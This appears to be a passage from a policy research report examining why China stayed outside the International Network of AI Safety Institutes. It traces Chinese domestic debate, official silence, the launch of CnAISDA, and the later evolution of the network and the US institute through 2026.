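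China also had people doing the relevant work, as Elmgren and Guest found in their October 2024 survey, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, had been evaluating AI systems since 2018. The Shanghai AI Lab had published a test of whether models would help users with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, work very close to that of the British and American institutes. Concordia AI has documented more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations.

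Inviting some of the other candidates would have been awkward. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews AI models before companies can offer them to the public, so it has more power over Chinese AI than any institute would. The EU sent a regulator, so being one was not disqualifying. But the administration also runs China's online censorship, and Elmgren and Guest thought democratic governments might not want to deal with it. They considered another candidate, Peng Cheng Lab, unsuitable because of its military links. Even the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they recommended, had a testing platform whose "safety and values" section covered slander of the Communist Party.

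China therefore had people to send, but none had a clear mandate, and the hosts might have objected to some of them.

### The debate in China from June to November 2024

The first public support for a Chinese institute came from scientists. In June the Beijing Academy's annual conference included a panel on AI safety. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panellists, responding to comments from Max Tegmark, a physicist based in the United States, were enthusiastic about a possible Chinese institute.

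In the same month, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", which he called "complementary" to the institutes abroad. Elmgren and Guest doubted that the network was doing much. Its website was only in English, and the homepage merely linked to work the members had already done.

In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further and publicly called at a conference for China to set up an institute so that it could take part in the growing network, according to Elmgren and Guest. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Their call is the best evidence that prominent people in China wanted the country to join.

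Exactly what Yao and Zhang proposed is unclear. Both spoke in Shanghai in early July, during the World AI Conference. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a summary by the Tsinghua policy institute that organised Yao's session, reports that he urged China to develop better ways of evaluating AI and a governance framework suited to its own conditions. Concordia AI, which hosted Zhang's session, lists five proposals from his speech, including devoting a tenth of AI research effort to safety. Neither summary mentions an institute. Yao and Zhang may have called for one at another event, or the summaries may have left it out.

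The Communist Party's leaders met from 15 to 18 July for the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for about five years. Their decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "an AI safety supervision and regulation system" and notes that the Chinese word for "safety" can also mean "security". The clause appears near others on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, so he concluded that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. An official explanation of the decision was vaguer and referred to risks to jobs, privacy and international relations.

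After the decision, supporters of an institute could say that the party's leadership cared about AI safety. But the decision did not mention an institute, and "supervision and regulation" describes a regulator better than an institute. The British government had said that its own institute was not a regulator. China already had the Cyberspace Administration to regulate AI, so officials could have carried out the decision without founding a new body.

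Meanwhile, organisations in Shanghai and Beijing set up their own AI safety bodies. A unit of the Shanghai AI Lab and a local certification centre launched the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory in July, with support from two city departments. In early 2025, Concordia AI wrote that it had seen no news of the laboratory's activity since the launch. In September, several organisations founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with Zeng as its director. It called itself "Beijing-AISI" in English, using the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute. In October, a month before the network met in San Francisco, it hosted a meeting with the British institute, one of the network's two main organisers.

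Zeng also spoke at the United Nations in September, where he used a slide to present a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. DigiChina's account shows that this is a literal translation of the Chinese name of CnAISDA, the counterpart body that China launched in February 2025. A website with the same Chinese name had appeared by September, but it named no people or organisations.

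Somebody had therefore chosen the name about five months before the launch, around the time the hosts announced the network's members. It is less clear whether the government had approved anything, because policy experts in Beijing were still saying in late October and early November that China had not announced its counterpart.

The rivalry that Singer and colleagues describe is a plausible reason for the delay, but there may have been fewer rivals than names. Zeng announced the June network, directed the Beijing institute and presented the September slide, so some of the apparent competition may have been one well-connected scientist trying several approaches.

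### Kenya, Australia, Germany and Italy

The network would have been smaller if it had required members to have an institute. According to CSIS, only five of the ten founding members had launched an institute or an equivalent office by the autumn of 2024: the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Canada and South Korea had announced plans. France had a new programme for evaluating AI, run by two research bodies, but had not yet called it an institute. Elmgren and Guest also counted Canada and France, which still leaves three members without an institute.

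The hosts did not require a signature on the Statement of Intent either, since Kenya got a seat without one.

| Government | National institute in autumn 2024 | Statement of Intent | Seoul ministerial statement | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | None | Not signed | Signed | Founding member |
| Australia | None | Signed | Signed | Founding member |
| France | Evaluation programme only | Signed | Signed | Founding member |
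| Germany | None announced | Signed | Signed | Through the EU |
| Italy | None announced | Signed | Signed | Through the EU |
| China | None | Not signed | Not signed | None |

Kenya is the most useful comparison because it had no institute and had not signed the founding text. Australia had at least signed in Seoul, so the hosts might have felt obliged to include it. They had no such obligation to Kenya and must have chosen to add it. Germany and Italy are weaker evidence because the EU represented them, although France, also a member, had its own seat.

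Elmgren and Guest wrote that neither China nor Kenya had signed "the Seoul declaration that launched the network", but they seem to have conflated the Statement of Intent with the ministerial statement. Every founding member, including Kenya, had signed the ministerial statement, and China had not. Signing it could conceivably have been an unwritten condition of membership, but nobody involved has said so.

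Kenya may also be a poor guide to how the hosts would have treated China. They may have wanted an African member without expecting much technical work from it, but they might reasonably have expected a leading AI power to have a proper laboratory with a clear mandate. CSIS also took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way, so the hosts may have accepted countries that plausibly intended to create an institute but did not yet have one. The Chinese government had not publicly declared such an intention.

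The strongest remaining version of this explanation is that China was left out because its government had not said it wanted to take part. Setting up an institute would have been one way to say so, and sending a letter would have been another. In this sense, DigiChina could be right that the missing institute "at least in part" kept China out.

It still assumes that the hosts would have welcomed China if it had wanted to join. A country could join without an institute or a signature on the Statement of Intent, but its government may well have had to be willing to join and acceptable to the hosts. Kenya's government met both conditions. It is uncertain whether China was willing, and Raimondo's remarks in May suggest that it was also uncertain whether the hosts would accept China, at least at the start.

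### The circular problem

Elmgren and Guest pointed out that doubts about an invitation could have delayed a Chinese institute. If Beijing believed that Britain or, more likely, the United States could keep China out of the network, it had less reason to found one, and the possible embarrassment of being refused would also have deterred it.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Beijing values membership at 10 points, the effort and bureaucratic conflict of founding an institute at minus 3, and a public snub at minus 5. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of an invitation, it can expect to gain 5 points from membership but lose 3 from founding the institute and 2.5 from the risk of a snub, so it is better off doing nothing. The institute becomes worthwhile only when the chance rises above about 53 per cent. Without the fear of a snub, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

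The hosts may have invited other countries because they saw no Chinese institute and no sign of official interest, and Beijing may have grown more doubtful because it wasn't invited. Each side could have kept waiting for the other even if both wanted China to join. A private assurance from Washington or London might have ended the wait, but there is no public sign that either gave one.

There is little evidence that this neat explanation is correct. Elmgren and Guest offered it as a possibility, DigiChina reported the fear of embarrassment as private speculation, and no Chinese official seems to have confirmed it.

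Fear of exclusion could also have pushed Beijing toward creating an institute. Sheehan writes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance, and that signing the Bletchley Declaration was a way to stay included. Yao and Zhang apparently wanted an institute for much the same reason.

China eventually launched CnAISDA without any publicly known promise of membership, and when the new American administration was less interested in AI safety. This suggests that fear of a snub was not an absolute obstacle. But CnAISDA was a coalition of existing bodies, which was easier to set up than a new agency and avoided a fight over which body would be chosen. If founding an institute in the example takes away 1 point instead of 3, Beijing needs only a 40 per cent chance of an invitation. The circular problem and the rivalry among Chinese bodies may therefore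 have made each other worse in 2024, since a domestic fight was harder to justify when an invitation was uncertain.

### The United Nations and the Western-led summits

Perhaps China did not much want to join. It had long preferred to handle AI governance through the United Nations, and in 2024 it was having success there. In July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries develop their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an action plan on the same subject. In the network, by contrast, China would have been one member of a small group chaired by the United States.

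But the preference was not exclusive. China also co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in March, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one, according to Concordia AI. China had sent delegations to Bletchley and Seoul. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government, said in Shanghai in July that China was open to working with all countries on AI safety and wanted to be included in global discussions.

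Supporting the UN was also compatible with wanting a Chinese institute. In his 13 September speech, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, Zeng (2024) called for a global framework with the UN as its "main channel" and said that China needed laboratories, research institutions and evaluation centres for AI safety. He also criticised exclusive international arrangements, so he presumably wanted Chinese institutes to work with foreign ones on more equal terms.

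China's attendance at the summits is good evidence that it wanted a say, but weaker evidence that it would have joined the network. A summit takes two days, and the Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little. Membership would have meant ongoing work on common testing methods with governments that were restricting China's access to chips.

China's preference for working through the UN probably made an institute less urgent and may have made Beijing reluctant to ask for a place in the network. It does not explain why Beijing would have turned down an invitation, especially as Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as proof that China was willing to work on frontier AI outside the UN.

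### Whether China asked to join

There is no public record of China asking to join the network. Yao and Zhang's call comes closest, but they were academics taking part in a debate within China and could not apply on the government's behalf. The same is true of Xue, who wanted China to be included.

If China had asked to join, some of the detailed accounts would probably mention it. CISS warned of an exclusive Western bloc in its preview of the San Francisco meeting, and an unanswered application from Beijing would have strengthened its complaint, but the preview did not mention one. Concordia AI's review of Chinese AI diplomacy in 2024 does not mention one either, and Singer and colleagues report no approach to the network in their history of CnAISDA.

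This makes a formal application in 2024 unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against informal contacts. A Chinese diplomat could have asked an American or British official whether an application would succeed, received a discouraging answer and decided not to apply. Neither government would have had much reason to publish that conversation.

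## What Beijing said in public

Chinese officials seem to have said nothing about the network by name when its founders announced it in May 2024, when the Americans named its members in September or when it met in November. Their frequent comments on AI governance in those months were about the United Nations, China's own initiatives and its talks with Washington. The few Chinese comments on the network came from academics, a university centre and unnamed people at a later summit in Paris.

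### The Foreign Ministry's press conferences

China's Foreign Ministry holds a press conference on most weekdays and publishes the transcripts, so an official reaction to the network would probably have appeared there. The first relevant transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 21, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), is from the day the leaders issued the Statement of Intent. Nobody at the press conference mentioned Seoul. Bloomberg asked about the previous week's Geneva talks, and Wang said China was ready to "step up exchanges and cooperation on AI" with the United States.

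Nobody mentioned the network in the ministry's transcripts for 22 and 23 May, 18 and 19 September, or 19, 20 and 22 November either.

| Press conference in 2024 | Stage of the network | Remarks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Leaders announce the plan | Ready to cooperate with the United States |
| 22 May | Ministers meet in Seoul | None |
| 23 May | Day after the Seoul summit | None |
| 18 September | Americans name the members | None |
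| 19 September | Day after the announcement | Foreign minister to attend a Chinese event on AI cooperation during his UN visit |
| 19 November | Day before the San Francisco meeting | President Xi has called for more international AI governance |
| 20 November | Meeting opens | None, though the spokesperson promotes a Chinese initiative on data |
| 22 November | Day after the meeting | None |

Some of these press conferences were held too early to be very informative. The ministry posted the 20 November transcript at 7 p.m. in Beijing, when it was 3 a.m. in San Francisco. The American announcement of 18 September probably also came after that day's press conference. The press conferences of 22 and 23 May, 19 September and 22 November are more informative.

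Reporters were partly responsible for the silence, because none of them asked about the network on those days. They had more urgent subjects to ask about. On 23 May China had just begun military drills around Taiwan, and on 19 September a Japanese boy had died after a stabbing in Shenzhen.

But the ministry does not depend on foreign reporters to raise a subject, because Chinese outlets often ask questions that let it promote government policy. On 26 September The Paper, a Shanghai news site, asked what China hoped to achieve with its new plan for AI capacity-building, and on 20 November Dragon TV invited the spokesperson to comment on the data initiative. If the ministry had wanted to protest against the network, a friendly reporter could presumably have asked about it.

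On 19 September, a day after the Americans named the network's members, the spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "patching up small groupings against China". He was answering a question about Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, who had called China the greatest challenge in American history. Lin mentioned the groupings together with military alliances. Nothing in the exchange concerned AI, though the remark is easy to misread as a comment on the network.

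State media were almost as quiet. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), a China Daily report on the summit, listed the ten countries and the EU that had adopted the Seoul Declaration but mentioned neither the network nor China's absence from the list. The newspaper had complained loudly eight months earlier, when Britain was considering inviting China to only part of the Bletchley summit.

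The November opinion article by Li and Li is an exception because it named the network and noted China's absence. Its tone was fairly polite. The two academics called the Seoul agreement "an important step toward multilateral cooperation" and wrote that China's absence did not mean it was indifferent to AI safety. They could speak only for themselves, and China Daily added a note that their views were not necessarily its own.

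### Possible reasons for the silence

If Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of not being invited, they had good reason not to protest, because a protest would have drawn attention to the snub. They may also have wanted to keep the option of joining. By September somebody in China had already chosen the name of the future counterpart body, and it would have been awkward to denounce a group that this body might later apply to join.

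Another possible reason is that Beijing could have raised any objections to the network in private, without putting its AI talks with the United States at risk. In late August, three weeks before the Americans named the members, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, in China. According to the Chinese account, as reported in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, Wang and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time".

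Or officials may not have cared much. The network had ten members and no budget of its own, while more than 140 countries had just co-sponsored China's resolution at the United Nations.

The silence is weak evidence that the hosts did not formally reject China. The ministry protests readily when it feels wronged, and in these transcripts it condemned an American arms sale to Taiwan and visa restrictions on Hong Kong officials. If China had applied and been rejected, it would probably have complained, at least through a newspaper. But the silence does little to show whether the hosts deliberately did not invite China, never considered it, or correctly guessed that it was not interested, because officials could have reacted the same way in each case.

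### An older complaint about exclusive groups

Beijing objected to exclusive groups in AI before the network existed. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles on AI, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and seven months before leaders at the Seoul summit announced the network. In it, the Chinese government opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI.

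The government also used the initiative to propose an alternative through the UN. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by MIRI, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes the initiative's support for UN discussions "to establish an international institution to govern AI". The initiative called for systems to test and evaluate AI according to risk. So in October 2023 Beijing had publicly endorsed the kind of work that the network would do, but preferred to pursue international governance through the UN.

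In the initiative, Beijing objected to groups that hold back other countries' technology. That describes American export controls much better than a network for comparing tests, since nobody needs the network's permission to build a model. CISS, the Tsinghua centre, gave a reason the objection might also apply to the network. In its preview of the San Francisco meeting, it argued that common Western testing standards could become a technical barrier for countries outside the group. This worry is reasonable if governments start requiring the tests before a product can be sold, but the network's members had no such requirement in 2024. CISS also expected benefits from the meeting, including better coordination and lower costs for companies that operate in several countries.

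Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Oliver Dowden said that China might not belong in some sessions, and the network's founders came out of one of them. After his remark, the nationalist newspaper Global Times quoted Qin An, an expert on counter-terrorism and cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. Qin said that the "so-called like-minded countries" were following an American strategy of forming a "small circle" against China. He was not speaking for the government, but the Communist Party's main newspaper group publishes Global Times, so this kind of complaint was evidently acceptable.

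In 2024 Chinese officials focused mostly on larger gatherings. The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI governance "a major task for all countries" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024*).

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July. China held a roundtable there for ministers from more than 30 countries, who discussed minimum standards for AI safety, according to Concordia AI. The conference published the Shanghai Declaration, which supports a stronger voice for developing countries and the UN as the main forum for governing AI. It also calls for preventing hackers and terrorists from misusing AI. Raimondo had named one such danger, bioterrorism, as common ground with China six weeks earlier.

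On 25 September, a week after the Americans named the network's ten members, Wang Yi attended a meeting on AI capacity-building that China and Zambia hosted at UN headquarters. Geopolitechs reported that the attendees included Serbia's president, an Indonesian minister and senior representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations. China presented a plan covering infrastructure, training, data and safety. The meeting was probably not a reply to Washington, despite its timing. World leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly, and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) describes the meeting's purpose as carrying out the July resolution.

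On 22 November, the day after the San Francisco meeting ended, fifteen Chinese universities and research bodies jointly issued a report that came closer to a comment on the network. Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) blames "some countries" for drawing ideological lines and building "exclusive blocs", but names neither the countries nor the blocs. Its survey of international efforts covers the UN, the G20, the OECD and even the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, but leaves out the network. At least some contributors probably knew about the network, since one of the fifteen was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests AI models. They may have thought it too minor or too awkward to mention.

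Officials have kept using this language for other purposes. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported that in February 2025 ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun opposed drawing ideological lines in AI, in reply to a speech by US Vice President JD Vance. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Mao said AI should not become "an arena of confrontation". General remarks about blocs are therefore poor evidence of what Beijing thought about the network.

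### Fu Ying in Paris

The best-known Chinese remarks on the subject came at the Paris AI Action Summit. On 10 February 2025, at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, somebody asked Fu Ying why China had not established an AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that China had set up an equivalent with government support, meaning CnAISDA, and that it had chosen a network of existing bodies over a single institute so that everyone could take part. She added that China had attended Bletchley and had been following the development of other countries' institutes.

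In her centre's account of the event, Fu did not say that the international network had turned China away or failed to invite it, though she could easily have done so in her answer.

She was blunter about the United States, saying that "consistent US efforts to block China’s technological progress" had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation and that some major countries were trying to "shut down collaborative platforms". She repeated both points later that month in an article for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). There she called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of today's applications and of future systems.

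Fu's remark about "collaborative platforms" was more likely about restrictions on joint research than about the network, because she had just been talking about the damage to scientific collaboration. The phrase also doesn't fit the network very well, since its organisers had opened a new platform without China and had not closed an old one.

Fu had retired as a vice foreign minister and could not state the government's position, but she had unusual standing. Singer and colleagues count her among the influential figures whom CnAISDA brought together. They think its leaders' claim of government support is credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Xinhua, the state news agency, also distributed her Paris remarks in *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025). Her remarks are therefore good evidence of what Beijing was comfortable with people hearing abroad, but weaker evidence of what officials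 had thought in 2024.

The government adviser Xue Lan sounded more welcoming than critical. At CnAISDA's launch in Paris, he presented it as a counterpart to the foreign institutes and a way to make international dialogue easier, according to AI Safety in China.

The harshest Chinese criticism that names the network is second-hand. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, gives what it calls the Chinese delegation's perspective. In this view, the United States had long tried to isolate China from AI governance, and the Biden administration had used the network to standardise testing within the West, creating "a de facto regulatory framework that excludes China".

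Many Chinese officials may well have believed this, but the writer quotes no delegate, so it is hard to separate the delegation's opinion from the writer's own. The official delegation, led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile in Paris. The word "regulatory" is also too strong, because each member could ignore the group's conclusions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, eight months after the San Francisco meeting. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said the organisation would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to AI Safety in China.

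Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That is almost three times the network's membership, but far fewer than the 140 or so governments that had co-sponsored China's UN resolution, perhaps because joining an organisation is a bigger commitment. In August the plan to put its headquarters in Shanghai was still tentative, and it is unclear whether it has begun work since.

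It is unclear whether exclusion from the network caused this, but some Chinese observers had expected something like it. In February 2025, the Geopolitechs writer reported a worry that China might "feel compelled" to build its own system of standards in opposition to the West. Li and Li had argued in November 2024 that China's absence from Western-led coalitions showed the need for a broader forum. CISS had predicted that governments would start competing summits to increase their influence, though it considered this a waste of effort.

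The form of the proposal is perhaps better evidence. In 2023 Beijing supported discussions within the UN about an international institution. The new organisation is separate from the UN, and countries join it by signing an agreement, so Beijing had become more willing to set up institutions outside the UN. The network may have contributed by showing that a small group could start work without waiting for everyone else.

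But other things had changed by July 2025. The new American administration was less interested in international AI governance, which left more room for a Chinese alternative. DeepSeek's success had given China more to offer countries that wanted cheap and capable models. The global dialogue on AI that the UN had agreed to create in September 2024 did not meet until July 2026. Any of these could have led Beijing to act without the UN.

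Beijing had also wanted a forum of this kind before it had any reason to resent the network. Its own initiative dates from 2023, and in July 2024, four months before the San Francisco meeting, it opened an AI cooperation centre with the BRICS group of large emerging economies. If the Americans had admitted China in November 2024, it would have had one of eleven seats in a group that the United States chaired and that mostly compared tests. That would not have given Beijing the large forum it had been asking for, with many developing countries and an agenda that included access to technology, so Li would probably have made his proposal anyway.

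China's exclusion from the network may still have made the new organisation easier to promote, since most developing countries were also outside the network. Chinese diplomats do not seem to have made this argument in public.

A smaller Chinese project resembles the network much more closely. In July 2026, at a UN agency's AI summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If China built a substitute because it was left out of the network, this initiative is more likely to be it than an organisation for development strategies and governance rules. The link is still uncertain, because the academy was testing AI systems years before the network existed.

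## Whether China was admitted once it had a counterpart body

China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, in Paris on 11 February 2025. In July 2026, the network still had its ten original members. This suggests that the lack of an institute was not the only reason China had been left out, but the evidence is fairly weak because the members admitted no other country in that time either, and there is no public sign that China applied.

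### What China set up

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance lists eight existing institutions as CnAISDA's founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Lab
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that helped to organise the launch
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research and consulting body under the industry ministry
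- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

DigiChina reported that CnAISDA's website gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad. The website was only in English, so CnAISDA's founders evidently intended it for a foreign audience. The official list of side events at the Paris summit called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

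CnAISDA had less technical capacity to offer. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA itself did not test models, though several of its founders did.

Its relationship with the government was also unclear. DigiChina saw "no clear indication" that it was a formal government office, although ministries oversee some of its founders. Singer and colleagues thought the state planning commission might be the department behind it but could not confirm this, and they called its status "deliberately ambiguous". The ambiguity may have been useful to Beijing, because the government would be less embarrassed if foreign institutes turned down an association of universities and laboratories than one of its own agencies. This is a guess, but it fits observers' suspicion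 in 2024 that Beijing feared a snub.

At the launch, CnAISDA presented a proposal for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprinted. CnAISDA wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for governing AI, with safety institutes taking "a proactive role" in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. It also proposed international research networks, expert panels to identify and assess risks, and early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

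Much of this overlaps with the network's own mission, so the two groups did not disagree much about what institutes should do. The proposal also weakens the case that China's preference for the UN explains its absence, since CnAISDA's founders saw a place for both. However, they did not mention the network in the published text or ask to join it.

### Whether CnAISDA would have qualified

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes could have rejected CnAISDA without mentioning politics. Their mission statement described their institutes and offices as "technical organisations", and CnAISDA did no technical work of its own. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American agency NIST, described the members as "government bodies", which CnAISDA may not be.

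Neither objection is very strong. The network had already accepted members that placed the work in a university or divided it among several organisations, and it had accepted Kenya, which had no institute. If the members had insisted on a government body that tests models, China could have sent the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

Two of the other founders would have been bigger obstacles to admission. The China Center for Information Industry Development offers testing services to the military industry, according to Singer and colleagues, and the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List a month after the Paris launch. The members could still have dealt with the other six, but any official who proposed admitting CnAISDA as a whole would have had to defend including these two.

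### What the network did without China

The network met at least three times between CnAISDA's launch and the summer of 2026, usually alongside a large AI research conference.

| Date | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Findings from a third joint test, on AI agents |
| December 2025 | San Diego | New name, with Britain as coordinator |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit (planned meeting) | Members publish points of agreement on testing shortly before the summit |
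| July 2026 | Seoul | First guide to best practice |

In Vancouver the members discussed a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry lists representatives from all ten members except Kenya. Australia's contribution came from a government research agency, a university institute and two other organisations, so its government could take part without doing all the technical work itself. China could have used CnAISDA's founders similarly.

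In December the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name. The UK government said the change reflected a new focus on the science of measurement. The new name gave countries without a safety institute even less reason to think the network was not meant for them. Adam Beaumont, the acting head of the British institute, said that because companies develop advanced AI globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". The press release announcing the new name listed the same ten members.

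The guide that the members completed in July 2026 contains little that they would need to hide from China. According to UK AISI, it covers how to choose a test, make results from different testers comparable, get a model to perform at its best, keep records and find errors. The institutes had run into several of these problems in their 2024 trial. The members wrote the guide for outside evaluators and published it, so Chinese laboratories can use it too, although China had no say in what it recommends.

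The members don't share everything. In an article published alongside the guide, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, but said evaluators should withhold sensitive material such as data for testing biological or cyber risks. Governments can evidently work together on the guide without sharing that material with every member.

None of the members' public accounts of these meetings mentions a Chinese application, an invitation to China or a Chinese observer. The accounts mention guests from industry, research and civil society, mostly without naming them. Many Chinese scientists attend the same conferences, and some may have been among the guests, as in San Francisco.

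### India was not admitted either

India is a useful comparison because it was not a member of the network in July 2026 despite having its own institute. It announced the institute in January 2025, a month before China launched CnAISDA, and, like China, built it out of existing organisations. India had signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which China had not. It is also a democracy, and it hosted the summit at which the network planned to meet in February 2026.

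As India's case shows, a country could have an institute, friendly relations with most of the members and an interest in AI safety, and still be outside the network. India may never have asked to join, but the same is true of China, as far as anyone can tell. Nobody would conclude from India's absence that the members had decided to exclude it.

China's continued absence is stronger evidence that the members did not want it if the network was readily taking in new members. Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that the members did not want China and that China only lacked an institute. If the members did not want China, suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that it would still be outside in July 2026. If it only lacked an institute, that chance might be 30 per cent in a growing network and 80 per cent in one that was admitting nobody. China's absence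 would then raise the probability that the members did not want it from 50 to 76 per cent in the growing network, but only to 54 per cent in the other.

In 2024, the network's American hosts expected more members. The expansion stopped, and the change of government in Washington is an obvious possible cause. Australia, a founding member, had no institute when it joined, but it later contributed to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) through the Australian AI Safety Institute. This supports the idea that the hosts accepted some countries in 2024 expecting them to set up an institute later.

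China may also have lost interest, since a seat in a group of ten was probably worth less to Beijing by the summer of 2026 than in 2024. In July, the month the network finished its guide, one of CnAISDA's founders started an international initiative on testing models. By August, China's own World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 members, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

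### A different American institute

Donald Trump became president three weeks before CnAISDA's launch and cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, which chaired the network, resigned soon afterwards. China presented CnAISDA, a body designed for talking to foreign institutes, at the Paris summit. The US institute did not take part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

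In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but keep testing systems for safety and weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

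The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Commerce Department explains that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The change in the American centre's mission matters more for China than the change in its name, because the centre now tests Chinese models as the products of a rival. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its staff have assessed the model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai signed the voluntary safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, when it was called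 Zhipu AI.

NIST also explained in February 2026 why the United States stayed in the network, writing that the centre took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". American officials with that aim could hardly have proposed a seat for the Chinese government.

This is good evidence about 2026 but weaker evidence about 2024, when a different administration ran the department. NIST's position partly matches Raimondo's wish for like-minded countries to write the rules, but she had also hoped for wide participation in the end, and NIST did not repeat that hope.

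China's chances don't seem to have improved when Britain became coordinator in December 2025, as they should have if the only obstacle was that the United States chaired the network. The United States was still a member, and if the members decide by consensus, as CSIS believed, its objection would have been enough to keep China out. Britain also had good reasons not to provoke an American objection. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, names the American centre as one of the British institute's partners in testing the most advanced models.

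The 2025 test is therefore a poor one. CnAISDA removed one possible obstacle at about the time that the new American government added others.

### Contacts outside the network

Some members were willing to work with Chinese institutions directly. Singer and colleagues reported that Singapore had collaborated with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) and that the British institute had reached out to Chinese organisations. Some of this contact took place before CnAISDA existed, and neither country needed the network's permission for it.

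Singapore's work is the more telling example because it was technical. Singapore, a founding member of the network, judged that it could safely study the weaknesses of AI systems with a Chinese state-backed laboratory. But Singapore tries to stay on good terms with both the United States and China, and other members may feel less free to do the same. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to have trouble finding foreign institutes willing to test models with it.

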